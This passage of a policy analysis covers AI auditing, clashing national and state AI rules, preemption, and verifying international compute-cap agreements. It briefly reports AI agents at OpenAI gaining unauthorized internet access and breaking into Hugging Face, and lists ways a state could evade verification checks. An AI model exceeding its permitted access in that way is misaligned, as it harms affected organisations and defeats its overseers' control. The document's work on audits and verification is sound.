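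The Department of Transportation's inspector general found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process. But the FAA didn't fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash, and the process didn't ensure that Boeing's designated employees were independent enough. In at least one case, a designated employee raised concerns inside Boeing in 2016 but didn't pass them on to the FAA, according to Business Jet Traveler's report on the House investigation.

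Better information might not have been enough. Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX* (2020) reports that investigators found FAA managers had overruled their own technical experts "at the behest of Boeing". Democratic staff wrote the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *Final Committee Report*, but the nonpartisan inspector general confirmed the weakness in the employees' independence.

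Flying became much safer during the two decades before the crashes, so delegation doesn't make aircraft unsafe in general. It failed on a new feature in a familiar design, and the inspector general found that FAA guidance was weak on that combination. AI developers also tend to assess a new model by comparing it with the last one, as Anthropic largely did with Claude Opus 5.5. This saves a lot of work, but an auditor who accepts the comparison should look hardest at what the new model can do that the earlier one couldn't.

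### What this means for licensed AI auditors

**Selection and payment.** Under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, a very large developer would choose its own licensed verifier, as plants in Gujarat normally do and as X did. Losing its license would be a serious threat to a verifier, but Gujarat's auditors faced a similar threat and falsified readings anyway. The regulator could instead assign verifiers and collect their fees from developers.

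Randomly assigning verifiers would be harder to arrange than in Gujarat, which had dozens of audit firms. A verifier also needs months to learn a developer's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year where learning a client's affairs is expensive. If only two or three firms were competent, the regulator could let developers choose a verifier but forbid them to dismiss it without the regulator's consent. That would at least prevent a repeat of what happened to FTI.

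The FRONTIER Act's test of whether a model's benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk is even vaguer than the European duty to reduce systemic risk. Verifiers applying it would probably only check paperwork, as most of the platforms' auditors did. Narrower questions would produce more definite answers. An auditor can establish whether a hacking test came before or after staff began using a model, how many people could copy its weights, and whether anyone was monitoring agents during training.

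The July bill would let the Under Secretary of Commerce order a repeat assessment at any time, but it sets no minimum number. Gujarat's 20 percent recheck rate worked with hundreds of plants. An auditor who sent in false reports on 10 plants had only about an 11 percent chance (0.8¹⁰) of having none of them rechecked. At that rate, a verifier with one AI client, filing two reports a year, would have a 64 percent chance of escaping if both were false. It would be better to repeat a few randomly chosen tests from every report than every test from one report in five.

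The July bill sets no penalty for refusing a verifier's recommendation, and California's new auditor laws don't require an audit. Publicity would put some pressure on a developer, particularly one that sells to banks and hospitals, but X and Pornhub both withstood it. A deadline for fixing serious faults, with a limit on the model's use if the developer missed it, would make developers more likely to act on an audit's findings.

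### When nobody can measure the risk

All four conditions were easier to meet in Gujarat because pollution has a true value that someone else can check. The legal limit for particles was 150 milligrams per cubic meter. An engineering college with the right equipment could repeat the measurement and show that an auditor had lied.

Auditors' estimates of catastrophic AI risk can't be checked by repeating a measurement. One honest auditor might put the chance that a model helps cause a pandemic at one in a million, and another at one in a thousand. If pay depended on agreeing with a second team, auditors would learn to copy that team's assumptions. If two teams attacked the same safeguard and only one got through, the other might have been careless or just unlucky.

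Gujarat's auditors knew how to measure pollution, and the reform gave them a reason to do it. Changing who pays an AI auditor could make the auditor more honest, but it wouldn't help the auditor recognize a danger that nobody understands yet. In the Boeing case, the FAA misunderstood MCAS even though its own engineers had no commission to lose.

Testing the auditor instead of measuring the risk avoids part of this problem. Duflo and colleagues cite a theoretical proposal by the economist David Rahman, in which whoever hires a monitor secretly changes something and sees whether the monitor reports it. An AI regulator could plant false entries in a copy of a developer's test records, or train a hidden behavior into a copy of a model. Suppose an auditor finds 14 of 20 planted faults, or 70 percent, and also finds seven real ones. If the real faults are about as hard to find, there were probably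 about 10 in all, so about three remain. This estimate is too optimistic if the worst faults are of a kind that nobody thought to plant, but the test would still reveal an incompetent auditor before a catastrophe happened.

### Why have audits anyway

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, supports audits but warns that companies have long used them to get around regulation. It wants safeguards, standards and oversight of the auditors. It argues that audits can complement impact assessments and inspections by regulators if governments use them well.

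An audit can be useful without measuring catastrophic risk. An auditor at OpenAI in May could have reported the agents' unauthorized internet access without estimating the chance of a disaster. Many of the failures that could lead to a catastrophe are similarly ordinary, such as a missed test, an unwatched log or a warning that never reached management.

Published audits also give outsiders something to examine. Tech Policy Press called the first European reports the most comprehensive and independent analysis so far of the large platforms. Albert thinks they add little on systemic risk but agrees that they offer some basic visibility. Without them, the public would not have known what FTI found at X, or that BDO declined to judge the same duties a year later.

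The alternative to private auditors is usually a government agency, and the agencies in these cases have poor records too. Gujarat's High Court ordered audits because state inspections had failed to control pollution. New York's officials missed most of the possible violations that the Comptroller's staff found at the same companies, and the FAA's managers overruled their own experts. Government testers may well be better than private auditors for AI, but their work would need rechecking just as much.

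The more serious objection is that a bad audit can do harm, because a regulator that trusts it may stop checking for itself. Before the experiment, Gujarat's officials avoided that mistake because they assumed the reports were unreliable and barely used them. As a result, honest plants were paying for audits that had almost no effect.

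## Conflicting national and state rules and ways to align them

A developer that offers one model in California, New York, Europe and China has to satisfy four authorities, each with its own forms, tests and deadlines. Much of this work is duplicated, but in a few cases obeying one government could mean disobeying another.

### One model in four places

Suppose Heron's developer exceeds every compute and revenue threshold and wants to offer the model to the public in all four places in early 2027, after New York's law takes effect.

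| | California | New York | European Union | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | public | public | goes to the AI Office | none for catastrophic risk |
| Report on Heron | public by the day of release | public by the day of release | goes to the AI Office, normally before release | goes to the internet regulator, which must clear the service |
| Dangers to assess | weapons, hacking, serious crime, loss of control | same as California | weapons, hacking, loss of control, manipulation | 31 risks, but not weapons or hacking by name |
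| Outside testers | developer discloses whether it used any | same as California | normally compulsory | company can test itself |

The developer can write one framework for both American states and reuse most of it in Europe. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that New York also requires filings on who owns the company. For Europe, the developer has to add tests for manipulation and hire outside evaluators. According to CSIS, it can skip the evaluators if Heron is similar to a model already considered safe, or if the developer can't find qualified ones. The American bills generally require developers to keep records for the life of the model plus five years, while the EU requires ten years, so the developer can keep everything for whichever period is longer.

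The Chinese filing has almost nothing in common with the others. Testing whether Heron can break into a mock water plant wouldn't help its developer answer the Chinese regulator's questions about separatism, and the EU's AI Office would have little use for 2,000 answers about Chinese politics and everyday harms.

The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that Illinois has joined California and New York in enacting a frontier AI law. It can be hard to establish what a new law says. CSIS gives Illinois's usual deadline for incident reports as 15 days, while the Future of Privacy Forum gives it as 72 hours.

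### Extra work and real conflict

Two rules conflict only if a company can't obey both. New York's 72-hour reporting deadline and California's 15-day deadline don't conflict, because a developer can report to both states within 72 hours. California's publication requirement doesn't conflict with the confidential European report either, because California lets developers remove trade secrets and security details.

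Rules on political content are harder to reconcile. Under the Chinese standard, a model should discuss China's political system without producing forbidden content. An order Trump signed in July 2025 directs American agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. A version of Heron that passed in China would probably be unsuitable for an American agency. The developer could build two versions, but would then have to test two sets of safeguards.

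Access for foreign regulators could also cause a conflict. The AI Office can demand access to a model, and the American export letter in June barred foreigners from using Fable 5. If the AI Office's powers had begun two months earlier and it had asked to test Fable 5, Anthropic would have needed an American license to comply. Chinese developers have a similar problem, because China's Data Security Law forbids companies from giving data stored in China to foreign law enforcement without permission.

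Secrecy causes a milder conflict. If a classified American test showed that Heron could shut down a power grid, the developer couldn't include the result in its European report. It could run and report its own test, but it might miss what the government's testers had found.

### What the duplication costs

The best-known cost estimate for the EU's AI Act concerns high-risk systems such as hiring software. In a 2021 study for the European Commission, researchers led by the think tank CEPS listed the tasks the law would require, estimated the hours for each and multiplied by wages. For a system that cost €170,000 to develop, compliance would cost about €29,000, or 17 percent of the development cost. The Center for Data Innovation used the study to predict that the law would cost Europe €31 billion over five years. CEPS objected that the 17 percent applied only to high-risk systems, and only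 to companies that weren't already doing any of the required work.

That objection matters even more for frontier developers, because complying with another government's rules mostly means paying to adapt existing work. Suppose, using invented figures, that Heron's tests and documents cost $10 million and that adapting them costs $500,000 for each additional government. Three more governments would add $1.5 million, and thirty would add $15 million, which is more than the original work cost. If each of the thirty also required its own $3 million test, the extra cost would reach $105 million.

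A cost of $105 million is about 1 percent of a $10 billion AI budget, but it could ruin a company with revenue just above $500 million, since it is about a fifth of that company's revenue for a year. Many similar laws are therefore cheap to obey, but laws that each require a different test are not. So far the American frontier laws are similar, and their heavier duties exempt small companies. The complaint about cost is stronger against the many other state AI laws, such as those on chatbots and hiring, that small companies also have to follow.

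### The American dispute over preemption

Congress could pass a single federal law that overrides state laws on the same matter, which is called *preemption*. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to drop a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. The moratorium would have removed state rules without replacing them with anything comparable.

Trump took up the cause again that November, declaring that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard" (Jung, 2026, *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*). The executive order he signed in December created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to restrict some federal funding for states with "onerous" ones. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the task force needs a legal argument that a judge will accept. The obvious argument is that a state law burdens commerce elsewhere. That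 argument became weaker in 2023, when the Supreme Court ruled in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* that California could ban the sale of pork from tightly confined pigs, although nearly all the affected farms were in other states.

The dispute doesn't follow party lines. Governors Ron DeSantis of Florida and Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, both Republicans, opposed the renewed push for federal preemption of state AI laws, according to IAPP's *Renewed push to preempt US state AI laws gains steam*. Senator Marsha Blackburn, another Republican, proposed a federal floor. According to Reed Smith's *Federal AI activity and the growing tension over state preemption*, her bill would override only state laws that conflicted with it and would allow stronger ones.

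The Great American AI Act, a draft that Obernolte and Trahan released in June 2026, would place developers under federal duties modeled on the state laws. In exchange, states could not enforce any law "specifically regulating" the development of an AI model for three years. They could still enforce general laws, as well as rules on what happens after deployment.

Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, argues that the ban would reach much further than it seems to. The draft's definition of development includes training, fine-tuning and deciding whether a model is safe enough to deploy. If a state wrote a rule about selling chatbots to children that companies could obey only by changing how they train their models, courts would probably treat it as regulating development. Bullock cites *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012), in which the Supreme Court struck down a Californian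 ban on selling certain meat because it worked as an order to slaughterhouses, which only the federal government could regulate. By this reasoning, the draft would displace the frontier laws and parts of a Texas law against systems built to produce child sexual abuse material. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI objected, in a story on ArcaMax, that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts".

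The July FRONTIER Act was narrower. It would have displaced state rules on transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, including the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois, but spared laws that protect children. The sponsors wanted uniform standards rather than a patchwork of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The act is close to what Bullock had called a very reasonable compromise, in which federal duties replace state duties of the same kind.

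The bill still had two problems. AVERI, a research institute that works on AI audits, asked Congress not to displace state laws until their federal replacements were ready (Lori Trahan's office's *What They're Saying*). The bill's first verification reports might not have arrived until two years after it became law, and Illinois might have been unable to enforce its own audit requirement in the meantime. Daniel Parshall of the Canary Institute for AI Policy points out in *Congress moves at tech pace* that the bill didn't tie the ban on state rules to the federal duties. If a court struck down the duties, for example on free-speech grounds, the ban could survive and leave no rules at all. Parshall thinks adding one sentence would fix this.

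Stan reports that in September, Senate negotiators still wanted their bill to override state AI laws. By December, none of the three main proposals before Congress would displace stronger state laws. Hashim and colleagues call this a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable. If one of the proposals passed, developers would have a federal regulator as well as the state ones, which would add to the duplication unless states chose to accept the federal reports.

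### One rule or many

Expertise is a better reason for a single federal rule than cost. Bullock argues that the Commerce Department can write and enforce detailed technical rules in a way no state agency can. Illinois requires audits, but its law defines their quality only in general phrases such as "best practices" and lets developers pay their auditors. Bullock expects the auditors to compete for clients by being lenient, as auditors in Gujarat did. California has trouble getting even simple disclosure. xAI complies with SB 53 by publishing a framework that describes its precautions only in general terms, and the state has no realistic way to make the company disclose more.

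A state's rules also affect people who had no vote on them. If California made Heron's developer delay a release, hospitals in Ohio would wait too, unless the developer released the model state by state. But Ohio's hospitals also benefit from tests that California required, without paying for a regulator.

The case for many sets of rules starts with Congress's record. Eleven AI bills cleared committee in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Bullock's main worry about the June draft was that it would block state laws that might otherwise pass from 2027 to 2029, when models will be more dangerous than those the draft was written for. Only Congress could then update the federal law, and it might fail to do so.

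States can also test rules that Congress later copies. The June draft took some of its transparency rules almost word for word from SB 53. Legislators in California and New York removed mandatory outside evaluation from their bills, but Illinois kept it, so Illinois should show whether the requirement is workable. It will be harder to learn whether it makes models safer, because the same few companies sell the same models in every state, which leaves no unaudited developers elsewhere to compare with those audited in Illinois.

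Having several legislatures is supposed to make regulation harder to capture, because an industry that wins over one still has to win over the rest. The evidence is mixed. CSIS says outside evaluation was removed from the New York bill after fierce opposition, so companies evidently can weaken state laws too. But a defeat in California's legislature still leaves Illinois free to act, whereas one lost vote in Congress could remove all the protections at once.

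The best arrangement is probably a federal law that overrides each state duty only once a federal replacement for it is working. This would use federal expertise without relying entirely on Congress to keep the rules current.

### Common standards

A *technical standard* is an agreed written specification of, for example, how to run a hacking test or what an incident report should contain. Following one is voluntary unless a law or contract refers to it. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, covers how an organization manages AI, and Anthropic and other companies hold certificates for it. A certificate means that an examiner found the company's procedures suitable, which doesn't mean that any particular model is safe.

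In Europe, a company that follows an officially recognized standard is presumed to meet the matching part of the law, which gives such standards nearly the force of rules. But the standards for high-risk systems were late, and for frontier models the Code of Practice is serving in place of standards. California requires large developers to explain in their frameworks how they use national and international standards, so a good international test could become part of its system without a new law.

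### Accepting another government's tests

Under a *mutual recognition* agreement, which binds both sides, one authority accepts another's test or inspection instead of repeating it. Since 2019, the FDA and the drug regulators of all EU countries have been able to rely on each other's factory inspections, so a plant in Ireland usually needs only one inspection. Each side still decides for itself whether to approve a drug.

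That division would suit AI. The AI Office could accept a British test of Heron's hacking ability and still decide for itself whether the risk was acceptable. The British testers and the AI Office would have to assess the same version of Heron with the same safeguards, and the AI Office would need enough detail to judge how hard the testers had tried.

No comparable agreement covers frontier models yet. The nearest thing in American law is a clause in California's SB 53. It lets the state's emergency office designate federal reporting rules that are at least roughly as strict as California's, and a developer could then follow those instead. Congress hasn't yet passed any such rules.

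Recognition can also spread one authority's mistakes. European regulators had relied heavily on the FAA's certification of the Boeing 737 MAX. After the crashes, they carried out their own review and let the plane fly again about two months later than the FAA did. An agreement on AI tests should therefore let each side repeat a test when it has doubts.

### The network of AI institutes

Government AI institutes from nine countries and the EU formed an international network in November 2024. Its members included the United States, Britain, Japan, Singapore and Kenya, but not China. In December 2025 the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. It has no power over developers, and no member has to act on its results.

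Its early joint exercises used models that were already public. In the first, American, British and Singaporean testers all examined Llama 3.1 405B and found that small differences in method could change the scores. Later exercises tested models in ten languages and tried out methods for testing agents. This is useful groundwork for mutual recognition, since two governments can't exchange results until they know their tests measure the same thing. But the exercises haven't produced a shared verdict on a new frontier model. The British and American institutes came closer to one on their own in late 2024, when they jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release.

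The network also depends on members publishing what they find. Since the American center stopped publishing its safety reports, the other members have had less to compare with their own results.

### The Hiroshima reporting framework

The G7, a group of seven large democracies, agreed on a voluntary code of conduct for advanced AI in 2023, through talks it had begun in Hiroshima. In February 2025 the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, launched a reporting framework for the code. Companies answer a common questionnaire on subjects such as risk assessment, security and incident management, and the OECD publishes their answers.

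About 20 organizations, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, took part in the first round of the OECD questionnaire. Readers can now compare their answers to the same questions, but the OECD doesn't check those answers, and a company can stop reporting without penalty. The EU, California and New York all still require their own documents, so for now the questionnaire adds to companies' paperwork. The three jurisdictions could make it more useful by adopting its wording wherever their own reports ask for the same information.

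### Following the strictest rule everywhere

Companies sometimes align the rules themselves by applying the strictest one to all their customers. The legal scholar Anu Bradford named this the *Brussels effect* because the EU often sets strict rules for a market too large for companies to abandon. The practice is voluntary, and it lasts only while offering one global product is cheaper than offering several.

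CSIS doubts that the Brussels effect explains why the frontier rules are so similar. The 10²⁶ threshold came from President Biden's 2023 order, and many of the same experts worked on several of the texts. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, for example, supported California's SB 1047 before helping to lead the drafting of the European code. The companies also helped shape the rules, so the law often requires what they were already doing.

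Testing duties are the most likely to spread in this way. Once the developer has tested Heron for the AI Office, Americans also benefit from anything it fixes in the weights, at no further cost. Limits on features spread less easily, because a company can switch a feature off in one country and leave it on in another.

### Whether strict rules drive models away

Several companies have delayed AI products in the European Union or withheld them. After questions from the Irish privacy regulator, Google released its chatbot Bard there in July 2023, almost four months after releasing it in the United States and Britain. Apple Intelligence reached iPhones in the EU about five months after American ones, and Apple blamed EU competition law. In 2024 Meta withheld its image-handling Llama models from the EU, citing an unpredictable regulatory environment, and wrote the exclusion into the license.

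These cases show that companies hold products back, but they are weak evidence about frontier safety rules. They all came before the EU's duties for frontier models took effect in August 2025, and they mostly concerned privacy or competition. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have since signed the safety code and continued to sell in Europe.

Developers' threats to leave are a poor guide to what they will do. In May 2023 OpenAI's Sam Altman said the company might stop operating in Europe if it couldn't comply with the AI Act, but two days later he said it had no plans to leave. No frontier developer appears to have left California because of SB 53. xAI has gone to court over a different California law, on disclosing training data. A judge refused to suspend the law while the case continues, and the state has asked an appeals court to uphold that decision, according to Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th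 Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*.

It is also hard to attribute the absence of American chatbots from China to the filing rules, since OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their services there anyway. The clearest case of a government taking a frontier model off the market occurred in the United States, where the June export letter led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 everywhere.

The size of the market explains much of this. If Europe brought a developer $3 billion a year, staying out for three months would cost $750 million, many times the cost of extra tests and reports. But if a state or country that brought in $5 million a year demanded its own $3 million test for every new model, a developer releasing several models a year would do better to leave. Small jurisdictions therefore have the most to gain from accepting somebody else's tests.

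## International agreements and how to verify them

If one country blocks a dangerous model, a company in another may release something similar a few months later. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures this gap on a common index of benchmark scores. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, had a score that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI, using a different index, puts the average lag since January at four months. An American approval law could have stopped Amazon, but not Moonshot, from publishing its model's weights.

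These figures compare released models, and Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private ones. They also measure general ability, so the lag in hacking or biology could be longer or shorter.

The value of a three-month delay depends on how fast defenders work. If they repair half of the remaining software flaws every month, an eighth are left after three months. If repairing half takes them a year, 84 percent are left after three months. Browsers are probably closer to the first case and water plants to the second. Even for browsers, a repair helps only once it reaches users. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that the open-weight model GLM 5.3 turned public Firefox security fixes into working attacks before the fixes reached users' browsers, for about $1,000 each. Three months is too short to develop and stockpile a vaccine against a pathogen.

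### When it pays to keep an agreement

Suppose two governments agree not to train models above a certain size. A government that cheats undetected gains *G*, and one that gets caught loses *L*, perhaps through trade sanctions. If the chance of detection is *d*, cheating is worth

(1 − *d*) × *G* − *d* × *L*,

compared with zero for keeping the agreement. Compliance therefore pays when

*d* > *G*/(*G* + *L*).

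With *G* = 10 and *L* = 40, a 20 percent chance of detection is enough. But *L* depends on whether other countries would actually impose the sanctions. If there is only an even chance that they would, the expected loss falls to 20 and the required chance of detection rises to 33 percent.

A government may also fear that its rival is cheating. Suppose it sees a 10 percent chance that the rival is secretly building a model that would leave it at the rival's mercy, which it counts as a loss of 1,000. Suppose it also believes that only its own secret project would protect it. Cheating undetected is now worth 10 + 0.10 × 1,000 = 110 more than complying, so the required chance of detection is 110/150, or 73 percent. Better monitoring makes the government's own cheating riskier and also reduces its fear of the rival. If it sees only a 1 percent chance that the rival is cheating, the required chance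 of detection drops to 20/150, or 13 percent.

Now suppose the government isn't worried about its rival but thinks that any such model has a 2 percent chance of escaping everyone's control, which would also mean a loss of 1,000. Cheating then has an expected loss of 20, twice what it gains, so the government would comply even if nobody could catch it. This holds only while it believes the rival is complying too. If the rival is going to build the model anyway, holding back removes little of the danger.

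Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the AI companies as being in a *prisoner's dilemma*, where each side does better by cheating whatever the other does. If their leaders believe what they have said about the danger, their position may be closer to a *stag hunt*, where each side prefers to cooperate as long as it trusts the other to do the same. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites Dario Amodei's estimate of a 10 to 25 percent chance of a catastrophe on the scale of human civilization. If the parties to an agreement take the danger that seriously, verification mostly has to reassure each that the others are complying, but if they don't, it has to deter cheating.

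### Whether regulation hands the lead to a rival

Opponents of strict rules argue that such rules would let China overtake the United States. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) reports that technology lobbyists appear to have used this argument to reverse a push for regulation in Congress. China's government also retreated from stricter proposals, amid similar discussion there that failing to develop was the greatest threat to security.

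The amount of lead a country loses depends on what the rule delays. A 30-day review before release would put each American model on sale 30 days later. By Raschka's figures, the lead over the best open-weight model would shrink from 93 days to 63 and then stay there, because the company can work on its next model while officials test the current one. The company would lose a month of sales and so have less money for chips.

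Delays in development add up. If a company builds a new generation every six months and a compulsory wait adds a full 60 days to each, it loses a 93-day lead before finishing the second. Amodei's proposed waiting period would cause less delay because researchers could keep using older models. Scher and colleagues, who favor a halt, estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, though it might now take closer to three.

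The argument is therefore a strong objection to a long halt by one country, but a weak one to a short review before release. Chinese developers also wait for clearance at home, and some open-weight developers probably train on the outputs of released American models. If so, delaying an American release would slow them down a little too.

### Certifying countries, inspecting sites or capping training

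*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposed an International AI Organization that would certify countries instead of companies. Suppose a country lets the developer of Heron, the hypothetical hacking model, sell it without the agreed test. The organization examines the country's regulator, finds that it isn't enforcing the standard and withdraws the country's certificate. Other members' laws then block imports of goods made with AI from that country, and perhaps exports of AI chips to it.

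Countries usually prefer to let others impose sanctions. Trager and colleagues therefore suggest making laws that restrict trade with uncertified countries a condition of certification, so that a member that failed to enforce them would risk losing its own certificate. Aviation has a milder version of this arrangement. The International Civil Aviation Organization sets standards for national regulators, and if a country's regulator falls short, the United States bars that country's airlines from adding American routes.

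Under this design, foreign inspectors don't need to enter a company's offices, because the national regulator deals with the company. That protects trade secrets, but other member countries have to trust the regulator. Customs officers would struggle to tell whether an uncertified model had helped to design a car. If the United States or China lost its certificate, many members would ignore the rules rather than stop trading with it. The proposal doesn't cover AI that governments build for their armed forces or intelligence services.

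An AI agency modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) would send its own inspectors. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, suggests such an agency and a Secure Chips Agreement modeled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). Countries would join because membership would give them access to advanced chips.

Nuclear arms control is only a partial model for AI agreements. AI chips, like enriched uranium, are scarce physical goods that few factories can make. But the chip that trains a forbidden model can also run a hospital's chatbot, so inspectors have to find out how chips are used as well as where they are. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty doesn't oblige the five recognized nuclear powers to accept inspections, whereas an AI agency would have to begin by inspecting the countries that own the most chips. The International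 Atomic Energy Agency also has to refer violations to the UN Security Council, where the United States and China can each veto a response.

In August 2025, the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI, whose 40 experts are to publish a yearly summary of the evidence but not prescribe policy or carry out inspections. The United States voted against the appointment of the panel's members. The Assembly also set up an annual dialogue between governments, with the first meeting planned for Geneva in July 2026. Even without inspections, the panel could matter a good deal if it persuaded governments that they face a shared danger, because they would then need much less policing than if they saw only a race.

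The strictest design limits training itself. Miotti (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, proposed a worldwide ban on training above an agreed amount of compute. Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, have since written a detailed draft. They want to prevent AI much smarter than people until researchers know how to control it, which they think could take decades. Their draft has these limits:

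- **above 10²⁴ operations:** no training
- **from 10²² to 10²⁴ operations:** training only with approval and monitoring
- **more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or the equivalent** (about $500,000 worth in 2025): only in monitored facilities

The 400-billion-parameter model described earlier would be 36 times over the upper limit. Companies could keep running the models they have but couldn't train new ones of that size.

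The draft also restricts research, which is its most controversial part. Ho and colleagues estimated how fast the compute needed for a given ability is falling, and Scher and colleagues give that rate as about threefold a year. If it continues, in five years 10²⁴ operations will achieve what 2.4 × 10²⁶ achieve today, and the cap will no longer prevent much. Scher and colleagues think a research ban is enforceable because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for it. Inspectors would interview those people and protect whistleblowers.

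Scher and colleagues concede that their agreement would mean giving up useful AI and America's lead, and would create powers that a government could abuse. They argue that these sacrifices and risks are worth accepting to avoid even a 10 percent chance of human extinction. That is hard to dispute if the chance is 10 percent and the agreement would remove most of it. A reader who puts the chance at one in 100,000 will think the agreement sacrifices an enormous amount, and work on verification will not settle that disagreement.

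### Six ways to check

To verify any of these agreements, a government has to confirm that its rival's declared computers are doing what the rival says and that there are no undeclared ones. Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent layers of checks for work that uses thousands of chips for months.

| Layer | How it would work | Readiness | How a state might defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
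| Security features in chips | chips keep records of what they ran | some features already common, but not secure enough for this | hidden flaws in the chips |
| Network taps | devices copy the traffic between chips and compare it with the declared work | needs new hardware and analysis methods | disguising forbidden work as permitted work |
| Power meters and other sensors | trusted computers repeat samples of the declared work and check that the total fits the power used | unsolved technical problems | data designed to fool the repeat |
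| Whistleblowers | staff report violations in confidence | could start soon | using a small, loyal team |
| Interviews | inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | could start soon | staff who lie well |
| Intelligence agencies | spies, intercepted messages and hacking | in use already | ordinary secrecy |

Baker and colleagues conclude that the checks on people could give some assurance with little preparation, but that a determined state could probably evade the technical checks until engineers make substantial progress.

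Inspectors could check a developer's account of a training run by repeating samples of the work. Suppose the developer divides the run into 10,000 stretches and saves the model after each. Inspectors choose 100 stretches at random, repeat them on computers that both sides trust, and compare the results with the saved models. If 5 percent of the stretches are false, the inspectors have a 99 percent chance of finding at least one, using about 1 percent of the original run's computation. But the same calculation can give slightly different results on different chips, and nobody can reliably detect data designed to pass the check.

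Newer work addresses the equipment needed for verification. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a "Secure Gateway Device" that would record a cluster's traffic for later checking, without either side needing to trust the other's processors. The design is so far only schematic.

Layers of verification that are weak alone can be effective in combination. If each of the six had a 20 percent chance of catching a violation, and they worked independently, at least one would catch it 74 percent of the time, just enough for the fearful government in the example above. But the layers may not be independent, because a small, loyal team at a secret site could evade several at once. More layers also produce more false alarms. If each layer had a 5 percent chance of wrongly raising suspicion in a given year, an honest country would face at least one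 accusation about one year in four, and the agreement would need a calm way to handle it.

### Finding hidden data centers

New chips are fairly easy to track. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) point out that one company, TSMC, makes almost all advanced processors, three companies make the memory that AI chips need, and only ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. A treaty could put inspectors in these companies' factories.

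Chips that companies have already bought are harder to account for. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips, 15.7 million of which it could trace to their owners. They expect investigators could trace many of the rest, but around a million might remain unaccounted for, enough for a hundred sites with 10,000 chips each.

The table shows what such sites look like, by their account, and how long each would take to train a model, assuming the earlier figure of 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per chip per second.

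| H100 chips | What an observer could see | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations | Time to reach 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | a power demand of about 10 megawatts and unusually large cooling equipment | 3 days | 9.5 months |
| 1,000 | cooling equipment like that of a hospital or hotel | 1 month | 8 years |
| 100 | something that fits in a 12-meter container | 9.5 months | 79 years |

Satellites can usually find the largest data centers if the owners aren't hiding them. One program for spotting data centers in satellite images found every site in its sample above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten think inspectors can't rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

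A strict cap is therefore much harder to verify than a loose one. A state could break Scher and colleagues' limit in a month with a cluster that looks like a hospital from above, but to break a limit of 10²⁶ operations in under a year, it would need a site that would probably stand out in satellite images. The proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would ban training above limits from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations, so some would be much harder to verify than others. A loose cap would become harder to verify over time, because the parties would have to keep lowering it as training methods improved.

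### Talks between Washington and Beijing

Governments are a long way from verifiable international agreements on frontier AI. CSIS notes that the international summits that began in 2023 with a focus on AI safety have shifted toward investment and adoption. The network of government AI institutes doesn't include China.

After a summit in Washington in September 2026, the United States and China announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange due by November. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which are nearly identical except that the White House calls the technology "Super Intelligence". ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, though some experts thought working groups could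 stop problems from escalating.

The incident channel is modest but could be valuable. If the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July had broken into a Chinese bank, Chinese officials might have suspected an attack by the American government. A phone call could have corrected that suspicion, although OpenAI took nine days to find out that its models were responsible.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. According to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), they agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, just after the United States had tightened limits on exports of advanced chips to China. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, lists chips and export controls among the disputes they left open. The next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had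 also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, as AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, points out that neither side has explained how this would work. Such an agreement would be very hard to verify, because satellites and power meters cannot show whether an officer read a computer's recommendation before approving it.

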